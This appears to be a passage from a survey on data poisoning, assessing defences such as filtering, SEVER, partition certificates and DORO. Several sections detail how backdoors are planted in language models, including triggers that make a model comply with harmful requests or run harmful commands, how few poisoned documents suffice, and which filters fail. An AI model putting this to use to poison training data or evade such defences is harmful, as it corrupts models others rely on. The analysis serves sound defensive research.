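Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed that defences that clean the training data can fail when the attacker knows them. These defences remove examples that look unusual based on their nearest neighbours, training loss or distance from the rest of the class. They caught existing attacks, which were not designed to evade them. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks that took the defences into account. By adding about 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

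Those were simple linear models. Tran and colleagues had argued that a neural network makes hidden poison easier to find, because training amplifies the signal a backdoor depends on. Qi and colleagues tested this assumption by designing backdoor attacks that leave poisoned and clean examples close together in the network's representation. Spectral signatures and related defences largely failed to find the poison, and the backdoors still worked, so a backdoor doesn't need the separation that older attacks produced. However, Abad and colleagues classify one of these attacks as stealthy in the network's features but visible in the images themselves, where another kind of check might find it.

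*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme test on language models. The poisoned data were short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests. A model fine-tuned on them came to favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and named it when asked for its favourite religion or president, which models fine-tuned on clean data almost never did.

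The attack survived all 11 data-level defences in the study, though one of these was a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. Some of the others used information that no real defender would have. For example, one was a language model that judged each example after reading a full description of the attack, including its target, and another was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's subject after each defence.

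| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

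Each figure comes from 50 questions, so its standard error is about 7 points and many of the differences are noise. The word-frequency filter and the judge removed less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as similar filters removed from clean data. The judge caught every poisoned example in several older attacks that the team used as a check, so the low removal rates were not due to badly built defences.

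Rewriting the answers cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24% and more than halved those for Catholicism and Stalin. Draganov and colleagues call even the best reductions marginal, which understates these results. Rewriting helped less on the larger GPT-4.1, where the figure for Reagan fell from 80% to 60%. None of these results would reassure a company about to release the model, but a defence that halves an attack's effect is still worth studying.

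The set-up also favoured the attacker, because every training example in the main tests was poisoned. Spectral signatures and similar methods look for a minority that differs from the majority, and here there was no clean majority. In another test, half of the 50,000 examples were clean and the model showed its preference mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The judge and the rewriting failed there too, but half is far more than the contamination rates that most defences assume. The result shows that reading the data may not be enough, even with full knowledge of the attack, but it leaves open whether a few planted examples can get past every filter.

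Some checks on the finished model worked better. When the researchers asked a poisoned model directly about its preferences, a second model flagged it as suspicious every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. This check was much less effective when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

### Damage without knowledge of the defence

An attacker who knows what defences have in common may not need to know the specific defence. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. The attack is not adaptive, because the attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between damage and stealth. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker aims only to do damage, and at $\alpha = 0.1$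 almost only to keep the poison close to the clean data.

The study covers three defences. TRIM repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points that fit best. Huber regression limits the pull of points with large errors. SEVER removes points whose gradients stand out. The researchers score each one by its gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{E_{\text{no defence}} - E_{\text{defence}}}{E_{\text{no defence}}} \times 100\%$$

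where $E$ is the model's error on clean test data. If the error is 0.20 without the defence and 0.25 with it, the gain is −25%, and the user would have been better off doing nothing.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, most defences had a negative gain. Even against the least stealthy attack, some helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data. Results for neural networks were similar, though on the loan data they were generally worse than those for linear models.

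A filter can do harm because it removes points even when it fails to find the poison. Suppose 100 of 1,000 points are poisoned and the filter removes the 100 that fit worst. If the poison fits well, all 100 removed points may be genuine, and the contamination rate rises from 10% to 100/900, or 11%. The removed points are also the unusual ones, which often carry the most information about where the line should go. In one illustration in the paper, TRIM removed several genuine points and no poisoned ones, and the fitted line was further from the correct one than with no defence.

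Without a defence, the stealthier attacks caused less error than the unrestrained ones. This is consistent with the theory behind SEVER, which limits how far poison can move a model but does not guarantee that the poison will be found. At a contamination rate of 20%, a bound proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ still allows a lot of damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, which considers the uncertainty of the model's predictions when rejecting points. They report that it improves on earlier defences when attacks are stealthy and there are many poisoned points.

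### A five-part vote against 100 poisoned files

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a poisoning attack on malware detectors trained on labelled files. The attacker wanted 60 particular files misclassified, half of them malware and half harmless, and planted 100 poisoned files for each. The attack succeeded on 92.1% of the targets, averaged over eight detectors. Five filters lowered this to between 82.1% and 86.7%. Deep Partition Aggregation, the partition-and-vote method behind partition certificates, lowered it only to 86.4%.

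But the researchers split the data into just five parts, and a certificate can cover at most half as many planted files as there are parts. Even a 5–0 vote is certified against only two planted files, since a third could make it 2–3. The attacker planted 100 for each target, which, if spread evenly, puts 20 in every part, enough to influence all five models. The theorem does not cover such an attack, so the experiment does not refute it, but the result does show that the vote gives little protection beyond what it certifies, at least with so few parts.

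To certify even one target against 100 planted files, the developer would have to split the training set into at least 200 parts and get a unanimous vote from the models trained on them. The training set has about 169,000 files, so each model would learn from about 840. Nobody has reported whether malware detectors trained on so little data would still be accurate enough. The paper doesn't measure this or calculate any certificates, although a test of the defence's guarantee would have to do both.

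Developers might defend better against this attack by finding groups of near-identical files and limiting their number or weight. Yang and colleagues recommend this because the poisoned files for each target are variants of one another, but they did not test it.

### When the attack is the weak part

Researchers who design attacks, like those who design defences, can be tempted to test them under favourable conditions. In 2021, Schwarzschild and co-authors tested published poisoning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on details of the set-up. Attacks that looked strong in their original papers often did much worse in more realistic tests, for example when the attacker prepared the poison on a different network from the one the victim trained.

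If an attack would have failed even without a defence, its failure against the defence doesn't show that the defence works. Abad and colleagues found that many papers leave out how often the attack succeeds without the defence, so readers can't check whether the defence made a difference.

Average success rates can also hide large differences between attacks. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 900 attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs of planes, one for each photograph and wrong class. Each attack poisoned 1% of the training data and was repeated with eight random starting points. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.4% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

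Suppose a defence had no effect on attacks that succeeded in all eight runs but stopped all the others. The most exposed images would be no safer, but the average attack success rate would still fall from 79% to 59%, which could be mistaken for protection of every image.

The difficulty of an attack can be estimated before any data is poisoned. Xu and colleagues train 100 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data for 40 passes each. After every pass they check whether the network classifies a given test image correctly, and the image's score is the share of these 4,000 predictions that are right. Attacks on images with low scores succeeded 93.8% of the time on average. For images with high scores, the average success rate was as low as 47.3% for some of the attacker's chosen classes. A second measure, which needs only a trained model, is the size of the smallest single training step that would make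 the model assign the image to the attacker's class.

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest images, since an attack's average overstates the threat if it works only on easy targets. For a defence, the worst case is the images that are easiest to attack. A hospital cares most about the patients with such scans, and it could use the same scores to find those scans and have a radiologist read them. The experiments also assume an attacker who knows the clean data, the network and the training method, so even the figures for hard images may overstate what a real attacker could do.

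### A defence that reports surviving

Some designers attack their own defences and report good results. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) defend language models that summarise documents. Their poisoned training summaries reverse a document's tone, add abuse, change a fact or introduce bias.

The first of their two detectors estimates how much each training example influences the model, keeps the top 20%, and checks those for signs of tampering. The second needs only the finished model. It slightly alters the opening sentences of test documents and measures how much more often the summaries then leave those sentences out:

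$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{share left out after the change} - \text{share left out before}}{\text{share left out before}}$$

A model that normally omits 5% of opening sentences and omits 20% after the alterations scores 3. Clean models averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the researchers flag any model that scores above 7.5.

They then tried attacks meant to defeat these detectors. When they spread the poison evenly over examples of high, medium and low influence, the first detector found 73.8% of it, down from 90.4%. The second still flagged the poisoned models, with an average score of 8.1. When they mixed the four kinds of tampering, the first detector still found 85.9% of the poison, and the second detector's score rose to 9.3.

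This is better evidence than most of the 183 papers offer, but still weak evidence about a determined attacker. Both attacks rearrange existing poison. Neither searches for new poison that would keep the second detector's score low, although 8.1 is already close to the cut-off of 7.5. A third test, listed as an adaptive attack, moves the alterations from the opening to later sentences, which appears to change the tester's probe rather than the attacker's poison.

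The paper's figures also differ between its introduction and its experiments. In the introduction, Thota and Nilizadeh report four adaptive attacks, after which their repair method still recovers 78–82% of the affected behaviour. The experiments section describes three, with recovery of 89–91% for the two relevant to the repair method. The defence may well be good, but other researchers should try to break it before anyone relies on it.

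### The minimum for a credible test

The tester should first run the attack without the defence, to confirm that it works on the chosen data and network. The tester should then run an attack that the defence was built to stop, as Draganov and colleagues did with their filters, so that a later failure can't be blamed on a faulty copy of the defence. A control that removes the same number of examples at random shows how much of any benefit comes from having less data.

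To test this, the attacker gets the full description of the defence, including its cut-offs, and searches for poison that defeats it. If the defence filters outliers, the attacker looks for poison that resembles clean data, and if it uses two detectors, the attacker tries to evade both at once. The report should state how much computing the attacker used, because a failed attack is weak evidence if the search was brief. Ideally, the attackers are a different team that benefits from breaking the defence.

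The tester has to fix the defence's settings without knowing how much of the data is poisoned, and try several amounts of poison, including none. The tester should report clean accuracy with every attack success rate and, for targeted attacks, give results for the easiest targets separately from the average. Abad and colleagues also ask testers to use different kinds of network and datasets of different difficulty, and to report running times and the spread across repeated runs.

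This is a lot of work, but it is feasible. Testing one adaptive attack, one stealthy attack and one old attack at four poison shares each, plus a case with no poison, gives 13 conditions. Running each condition five times on each of two networks, with and without the defence, takes 260 runs. At the average speed of Abad and colleagues' experiments, these would take about 16 days of computing, not counting the attacker's search.

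A certificate needs a different kind of test, since no attack within its budget can succeed if the proof applies. The tester should check that the program meets the proof's conditions, for example that training is repeatable and that adding a file never moves other files between parts of the training data. The published result should give both the certified budget and the clean accuracy. Experiments that exceed the budget are still useful, because a real attacker may plant more poison, but the tester should label them as outside the guarantee.

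## How many bad training examples must a defence withstand?

Researchers state an attacker's budget in two ways. The bounds from robust statistics allow a share of the training data, the contamination rate $\varepsilon$, while partition certificates allow a number of examples $m$. For a dataset of $N$ examples,

$$m = \varepsilon N$$

so with one fixed dataset it makes no difference which we use. It matters when datasets grow. Suppose the hospital's collection grows from 10,000 X-rays to ten million. An attacker who controls 1% of it goes from 100 images to 100,000, while an attacker who can plant 100 images goes from 1% to 0.001%. A defence that tolerates 0.1% contamination stops neither of them on the small dataset and only the second on the large one.

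Whether to describe contamination as a share of the dataset or as a number of examples depends on how the attacker gets data in. A supplier who provides one image in a hundred keeps a 1% share however large the collection becomes. Someone who posts documents on the web can't write more of them just because a developer has collected more of other people's text. Larger datasets should protect against this second attacker, but only if a fixed number of bad examples does less harm when mixed with more clean data.

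### What an attacker could plant

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an outsider could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60, enough to poison about 41,000 images in the first or 75,000 in the second. Both are large collections of captioned web images used to train models.

Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, using 1,000 images that an attacker could have controlled for at most $1,000. These made up 0.00025% of the data, and the trained model misclassified the targeted image as intended in 60% of cases. They looked for signs that somebody had already attacked two of the datasets this way and found none. Six of the ten datasets they first studied now have the integrity checks they recommended.

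One estimate is that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. But Wikipedia doesn't grow when a developer gathers more text from elsewhere. The same edits would make up 0.027% of a collection ten times as large, so even this powerful attacker can corrupt a limited number of examples rather than a fixed share of the data.

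### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether adding clean text makes a fixed number of poisoned documents less effective. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing time efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half that amount and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times.

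The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

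The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so as a share of the largest dataset, 250 of them come to

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents make up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens usually used to train a 600-million-parameter model. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and co-authors assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. In the largest dataset, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents, which is 620 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Anyone who planned around the 0.1% figure would have wrongly concluded that this attack gets harder as models grow.

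The "near-constant" threshold may still grow with the dataset. The researchers tried only three numbers of poisoned documents, which places the threshold between 100 and 250. It could have risen 2.5-fold between the smallest dataset and the largest, which had 43 times as much text, without showing up in the final results. (The backdoors appeared at similar stages of training in all the models, which suggests a smaller rise.) Even if the threshold did rise 2.5-fold and kept growing at that rate, poisoning a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take only about 600 documents.

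In most of these runs, the larger models were also trained on larger datasets. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution of the poison. Souly and colleagues therefore took an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model partway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share.

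### Fine-tuning, and what clean training removes

Fine-tuning gives a cleaner test, because the model stays the same and only the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, with poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarise the attack success rate with a fitted formula, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $m$ the number of poisoned examples:

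$$\text{success} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

For 80% success, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The count barely changes, while the share falls from 3% to 0.034%. The researchers acknowledge that other formulas might fit as well, so it is safer not to extrapolate far. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result with the language-switching backdoor, which needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

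*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for another fine-tuning backdoor, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its datasets had only 1,000 to 10,000 examples, so it supports the finding over a narrower range.

Further training on clean data slowly weakens a backdoor. In the partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate declined over more than a thousand further steps, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

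Training directly against the planted behaviour, by fine-tuning the German-switching models on German questions with English answers, worked much faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. But these examples opposed exactly what the backdoor did, and a developer who didn't know the planted behaviour would have trouble writing them. Ordinary safety training might do the same for a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, since it teaches the model to refuse them.

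### Why a small average error doesn't rule out a backdoor

Adding clean text probably doesn't dilute the poison because almost none of it contains the trigger. Poisoned documents may be 0.00016% of the whole dataset, but they are close to 100% of the documents that contain the trigger.

The same fact limits what bounds on average error can promise. Let $p$ be the probability that a clean input contains the trigger. The average loss on clean data is

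$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid \text{no trigger}] + p\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid \text{trigger}]$$

If one input in a billion contains the trigger, getting every triggered input wrong raises a model's average error by at most one in a billion. Some defences, such as SEVER on convex problems, guarantee that the extra error is at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, ignoring constants. At 0.00016% contamination, this limit is only 0.13 percentage points, but that is still more than a million times the error that triggered inputs can add, so the guarantee does not rule out failure on all of them.

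To exclude the backdoor, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ would have to be smaller than $p$, which requires $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-18}$. A single bad example is a larger share than that of any dataset anybody could collect. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, as with an invented phrase or the mark in the corner of an X-ray, $p$ is zero and the average contains no information about the trigger.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026) is a theoretical study of how a language model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share of its training data, $\varepsilon$. It deliberately leaves out backdoors. The paper proves that in smooth problems the damage is usually proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In the models the researchers trained, the damage followed a power law with a non-integer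 exponent, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. In both cases the average damage approaches zero as the poisoned share shrinks, but a small average does not rule out severe damage on particular inputs.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) also studies triggered inputs, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Clean accuracy again changes only in proportion to the square of the poison share, even when the model misclassifies most triggered inputs. With 100 times less poison, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times stronger if the model's features are fixed, but only about three times stronger if the model learns its features, as modern networks do.

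Seddik and Seddik describe their result as consistent with the experiments of Souly and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why the number of bad examples needed would stay constant. Their theory assumes unlimited data, so it includes no such number, and it still requires a stronger trigger when the share of bad examples is lower. Trigger strength is also hard to define when the trigger is a phrase.

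### Would 250 documents be enough for something harmful?

The pretraining experiments tested harmless behaviours, with models producing gibberish or German. The AI company Anthropic carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and it limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not put the models through realistic safety training or a full set of defences. The finding also does not establish whether a filter would have caught the documents.

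Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could cause a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent (a language model that carries out tasks on a computer) runs a harmful command. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put each through a complete series of later training stages on clean data. Some backdoors survived. They were more effective in larger models, and ordinary benchmark scores did not reveal them.

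The number of poisoned documents mattered a great deal. For one kind of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, and on 1.4% when the share was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries worked. The drop may look steeper than it is, because the 20% comes from the most successful of three runs, which together averaged 10.5%, and the researchers ran the lower share only once. Still, the backdoor rarely worked with 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, so 250 is not a general constant. Even a rare success can be serious if it runs a harmful command on somebody's computer.

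This study doesn't settle whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters, because every model trained on the same amount of text, so a lower share also meant fewer poisoned documents. It also raises the question of whether to count documents or tokens. Its 2,500 poisoned documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, and totalled 500,000 tokens, while the 250 in the earlier study totalled 420,000. The attacker therefore used ten times as many documents but nearly the same amount of text. A direct test of share against number would use the same harmful behaviour and a fixed amount of poison in datasets of several sizes.

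### Can certificates cover 250 documents?

A defence must withstand more poisoned documents than the smallest number that works, because an attacker can plant extra to make up for those a filter removes. If a filter removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, and the gibberish attack would probably fail. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 and still have 1,000 left. A certificate would therefore need to cover at least 250 poisoned documents to be useful against even a simple attack on a language model.

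Most existing certificates cover far less. Levine and Feizi certified robustness to more than 250 inserted examples only on handwritten digits, and to just 9 on CIFAR-10. These are small image datasets, however, and according to the lethal dose conjecture, the number of poisoned examples a good defence can tolerate should grow in proportion to the dataset. Ordinary training doesn't seem to benefit from more data in this way, but voting could, because a larger dataset can be used to train more models.

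A certificate can't cover more bad documents than half the number of parts, so covering 250 takes at least 500 parts, and 500 are enough only if the vote is unanimous. If only 80% of the models agreed and the rest all voted for the same alternative, it would take 834 parts. The table shows the compute needed for the largest dataset of Souly and colleagues, keeping 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is assumed to be proportional to parameters times tokens, and the compute for running the models is assumed to be proportional to parameters.

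| Parts | Parameters per model | Tokens per model | Total training cost | Running cost | Most documents covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 21 | about 600 million | 12 billion | 1/21 | 1 | 10 |
| 500 | 26 million | 520 million | 1/500 | 1 | 250 |
| 500, with 500 times the text | 13 billion | 260 billion | 500 | 500 | 250 |

The 500 models in the third row together take far less computing time to train than the single large one, but each has only 26 million parameters, and a vote among 500 very weak language models is unlikely to match one good one. To keep the quality of the 13-billion-parameter model, the developer would need 130 trillion tokens and would pay 500 times as much for training and for every answer, which is unaffordable for a general-purpose language model.

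Free text is also hard to certify. If the models vote on each token in turn, the certificate for a whole answer is the smallest certificate among its tokens. Many sentences contain a point where two words would work equally well. The vote there is nearly tied, so the certificate for the answer is close to zero, even if either word would be harmless.

Voting looks more practical for fine-tuning, where all the copies can start from the same pretrained model. Levine and Feizi's models similarly shared features when only the labels might be poisoned. Withstanding 90 poisoned examples, the upper end of the GPT-3.5 Turbo result, would require splitting the fine-tuning data into at least 180 parts. With 100,000 examples, each copy would learn from about 555. The copies could vote on a single question, such as whether to refuse a request, and leave one model to write the answer. A developer would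 still have to test whether 555 examples are enough to teach a copy when to refuse. Voting also wouldn't protect against poison in the pretraining data, because every copy would inherit the same backdoor.

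## Can one method handle contamination and shift together?

A hospital with wrong labels in its data may also want to share its model with another hospital, so the model needs protection against both contamination and shift. Combining a separate defence for each can fail, because DRO gives more weight to the examples that the model fits badly, while trimming discards them.

A model trained on 100 X-rays might fit 90 of them well, with a loss of 0.1 each. Another five show children and have a loss of 2 each, and the last five are mislabelled and have a loss of 3 each.

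| Objective | Average loss it minimises | Weight on the 90 | Weight on the children | Weight on the mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| CVaR on the worst 10% | 2.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Trimming 10% | 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trimming 5% | 0.2 | 95% | 5% | 0% |

CVaR puts half of its weight on the mislabelled images, while trimming 10% removes the children along with them. Trimming 5% removes exactly the mislabelled images, but only because they have the highest loss. If their loss were 1.5, perhaps because they share a pattern that the model has started to learn, trimming 5% would remove all five children and keep all five mislabelled images.

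### The same conflict in deep networks

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested this on image networks. One method they studied, Just Train Twice (JTT), is meant for developers who have no group labels. It trains a first model with heavy regularisation, treats the images this model gets wrong as members of rare groups, and repeats those images many times in the training data for a second model.

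The researchers poisoned 1% of the Waterbirds training set, or about 48 images, which is close to the 56 genuine images of waterbirds on land. In a backdoor attack, the images JTT selected for repetition included 98.5% of the poisoned images, 94.6% of the waterbirds on land and only 5% of the images from the common groups. Across the attacks they tried, repeating the poisoned images raised the attack success rate by 15 to 97 percentage points.

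They also tested a poisoning defence that removes training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. It removed rare images as well as poison. Worst-group accuracy was 41% when the rare images were removed and 55% when they were kept.

Combining the defence with JTT did not solve the problem. When the researchers set the defence to remove most of the poison, it left too few rare images for JTT to help. When they set it to spare the rare images, it left enough poison for JTT to amplify. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, no rule based on loss can distinguish poisoned images from rare ones.

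### DORO

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) combines trimming and DRO in a single objective. The researchers first show that outliers are a problem for DRO on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending. Two forms of DRO did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 worst-fitted of the 5,049 training examples, in five rounds of 200, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but both forms of DRO did much worse.

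At each training step, DORO does the following:

1. Compute the loss of every example in a batch of $n$ and sort the losses from highest to lowest, $\ell_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge \ell_{(n)}$.
2. Discard the top $m = \lfloor \varepsilon n \rfloor$.
3. Apply DRO to the rest and adjust the model. With CVaR, the objective is

$$\min_\beta \left\{ \beta + \frac{1}{\alpha(n-m)} \sum_{j=m+1}^{n} \max(0,\ \ell_{(j)} - \beta) \right\}$$

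Nothing is discarded permanently, since an example that loses its place in one step can return in the next.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group. The χ² version of DRO raises an example's weight gradually with its loss, whereas CVaR has a sharp cut-off.

| Data | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ² | χ² with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
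| Celebrities' hair colour | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Toxic comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO improved on plain DRO in all six comparisons, but the clearest large gain was for CVaR on hair colour. The 4-point gain for CVaR on toxic comments could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals were ±4.4 points without DORO and ±2.1 with it. Zhai and colleagues write that DORO also consistently improves average accuracy, but average accuracy fell by 1.7 points with χ² on hair colour.

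Nobody knows how many errors the makers of these three datasets left in them, so the results do not show how DORO's benefit depends on the contamination rate. On hair colour, the best setting was $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$, which Zhai and colleagues guess is close to the true error rate. That share of the training set is about 814 images. The smallest group has about 1,300 images (0.8%), so a trim of this size could in principle remove more than half of it. As $\varepsilon$ increased, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell, as one would expect if trimming removes mostly errors at first and then more and more genuine images.

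Training with DORO needs no group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used group labels from the validation set to choose $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ and the stopping point. They tried several ways of choosing a model without group labels and found none satisfactory.

### When the errors have lower loss

DORO assumes that the examples with the highest loss are likely to be errors. In the X-ray example, suppose DORO discards the 5% of images with the highest loss, then applies CVaR to the five with the highest loss among the rest. If the errors have a loss of 3, all the weight goes to the children, as intended. If the errors have a loss of 1.5, DORO discards the children and puts all the weight on the errors. Plain CVaR on the worst 5% would then have put all the weight on the children, so the trimming step causes the failure.

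Zhai and colleagues prove a bound that holds whatever the order of the losses. If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the clean data, and the root mean square of the clean losses is at most $\sigma$, the worst group's average loss is at most the larger of

$$3 \times (\text{DORO objective}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

For the 95 clean X-rays, $\alpha$ is 5/95 and $\sigma$ is at least 0.47. The second expression is therefore at least 6.1, while the children's actual loss is 2. The theorem holds here, but it is far too loose to rule out DORO ignoring the children.

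Poisoned examples vary in how hard they are to learn. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that a few dozen planted images can be as hard to learn as a rare group. But the backdoor poison targeted by Anti-Backdoor Learning and the coordinated outliers targeted by SEVER often have low loss.

A related problem affects methods that identify outliers by distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) tested one such method, a version of transport-based DRO that can ignore a share of the data, on linear regression. The method did worst when the outliers were moderately far from the clean data, because they were harmful enough to distort the fitted model but too close for the method to discard them reliably. Its advantage also faded as the number of dimensions grew, because distances between points become more alike in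 high dimensions.

### Using something other than loss

Several methods try to avoid the conflict by judging examples on something other than whether a model gets them wrong. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) gives more weight to examples on which a first model is uncertain. With 30% of labels wrong on Waterbirds and the hair colour task, every version of the method had better worst-group accuracy than JTT. But the method needs a loss function that resists wrong labels, because otherwise the first model memorises them and its uncertainty becomes less informative.

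*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) corrects an example's label using the labels of its neighbours, the examples most similar to it. This suits random errors, because most neighbours then have the right label. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, report that a method of this kind gets much worse when the errors are concentrated in rare groups. An image of a waterbird on land may have mostly landbirds as neighbours, so the correction could replace its right label with a wrong one.

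Knowing the groups doesn't necessarily help either. If 5% of the Waterbirds labels are wrong, about 175 of the 3,500 landbirds on land are labelled as waterbirds. The rare group, waterbirds on land, then has only about 53 correctly labelled birds, so more than three quarters of it is mislabelled, and Group DRO would concentrate on it.

Jo and colleagues instead compare the training data with a small, correctly labelled validation set in which the groups are known. Their method, POTER, works in four steps:

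1. Build a reference set from the validation images, with most of the weight on the rare groups.
2. Use a pretrained network to turn every image into a list of features.
3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to transport the training distribution to the reference distribution, where the cost depends on the distance between features.
4. Give each training image a score $f_i$ for how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight, and train once in the ordinary way with weights

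$$w_i \propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

$\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau = 1$, an image that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 14% of the other image's weight.

The method compares a pneumonia image labelled "healthy" only with healthy reference images. It is probably far from all of them, so it gets little weight. A healthy child's image should be close to those of the healthy children in the reference set and get more weight. The method can separate the two cases because someone has supplied correctly labelled images of children, information that the losses don't contain.

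Jo and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, both when label errors are random and when they are concentrated in rare groups. The hospital would have to collect a reference set that covers every group it cares about and, as with the other defences that rely on a trusted set, keep it free of poisoned data.

### A joint guarantee for linear models

Li and colleagues, who treat contamination and shift as separate stages, propose two sanity checks for any method meant to handle both. The method should reduce to standard learning with outliers when there is no shift, and to standard DRO when there are no outliers.

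The transport method that performed poorly with moderate outliers fails the first check. Li and colleagues prove that as the allowed shift shrinks to zero, the method becomes a variant of CVaR that keeps the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest loss. On the 100 X-rays, with $\varepsilon = 5\%$, it would drop five of the well-fitted images and keep every error. Li and colleagues also criticise DORO, because Zhai and colleagues prove their bounds for the exact minimum of its objective, not for what the algorithm finds. Those bounds also rest on unusual assumptions, so they do not reduce to the classical guarantees when there is no shift.

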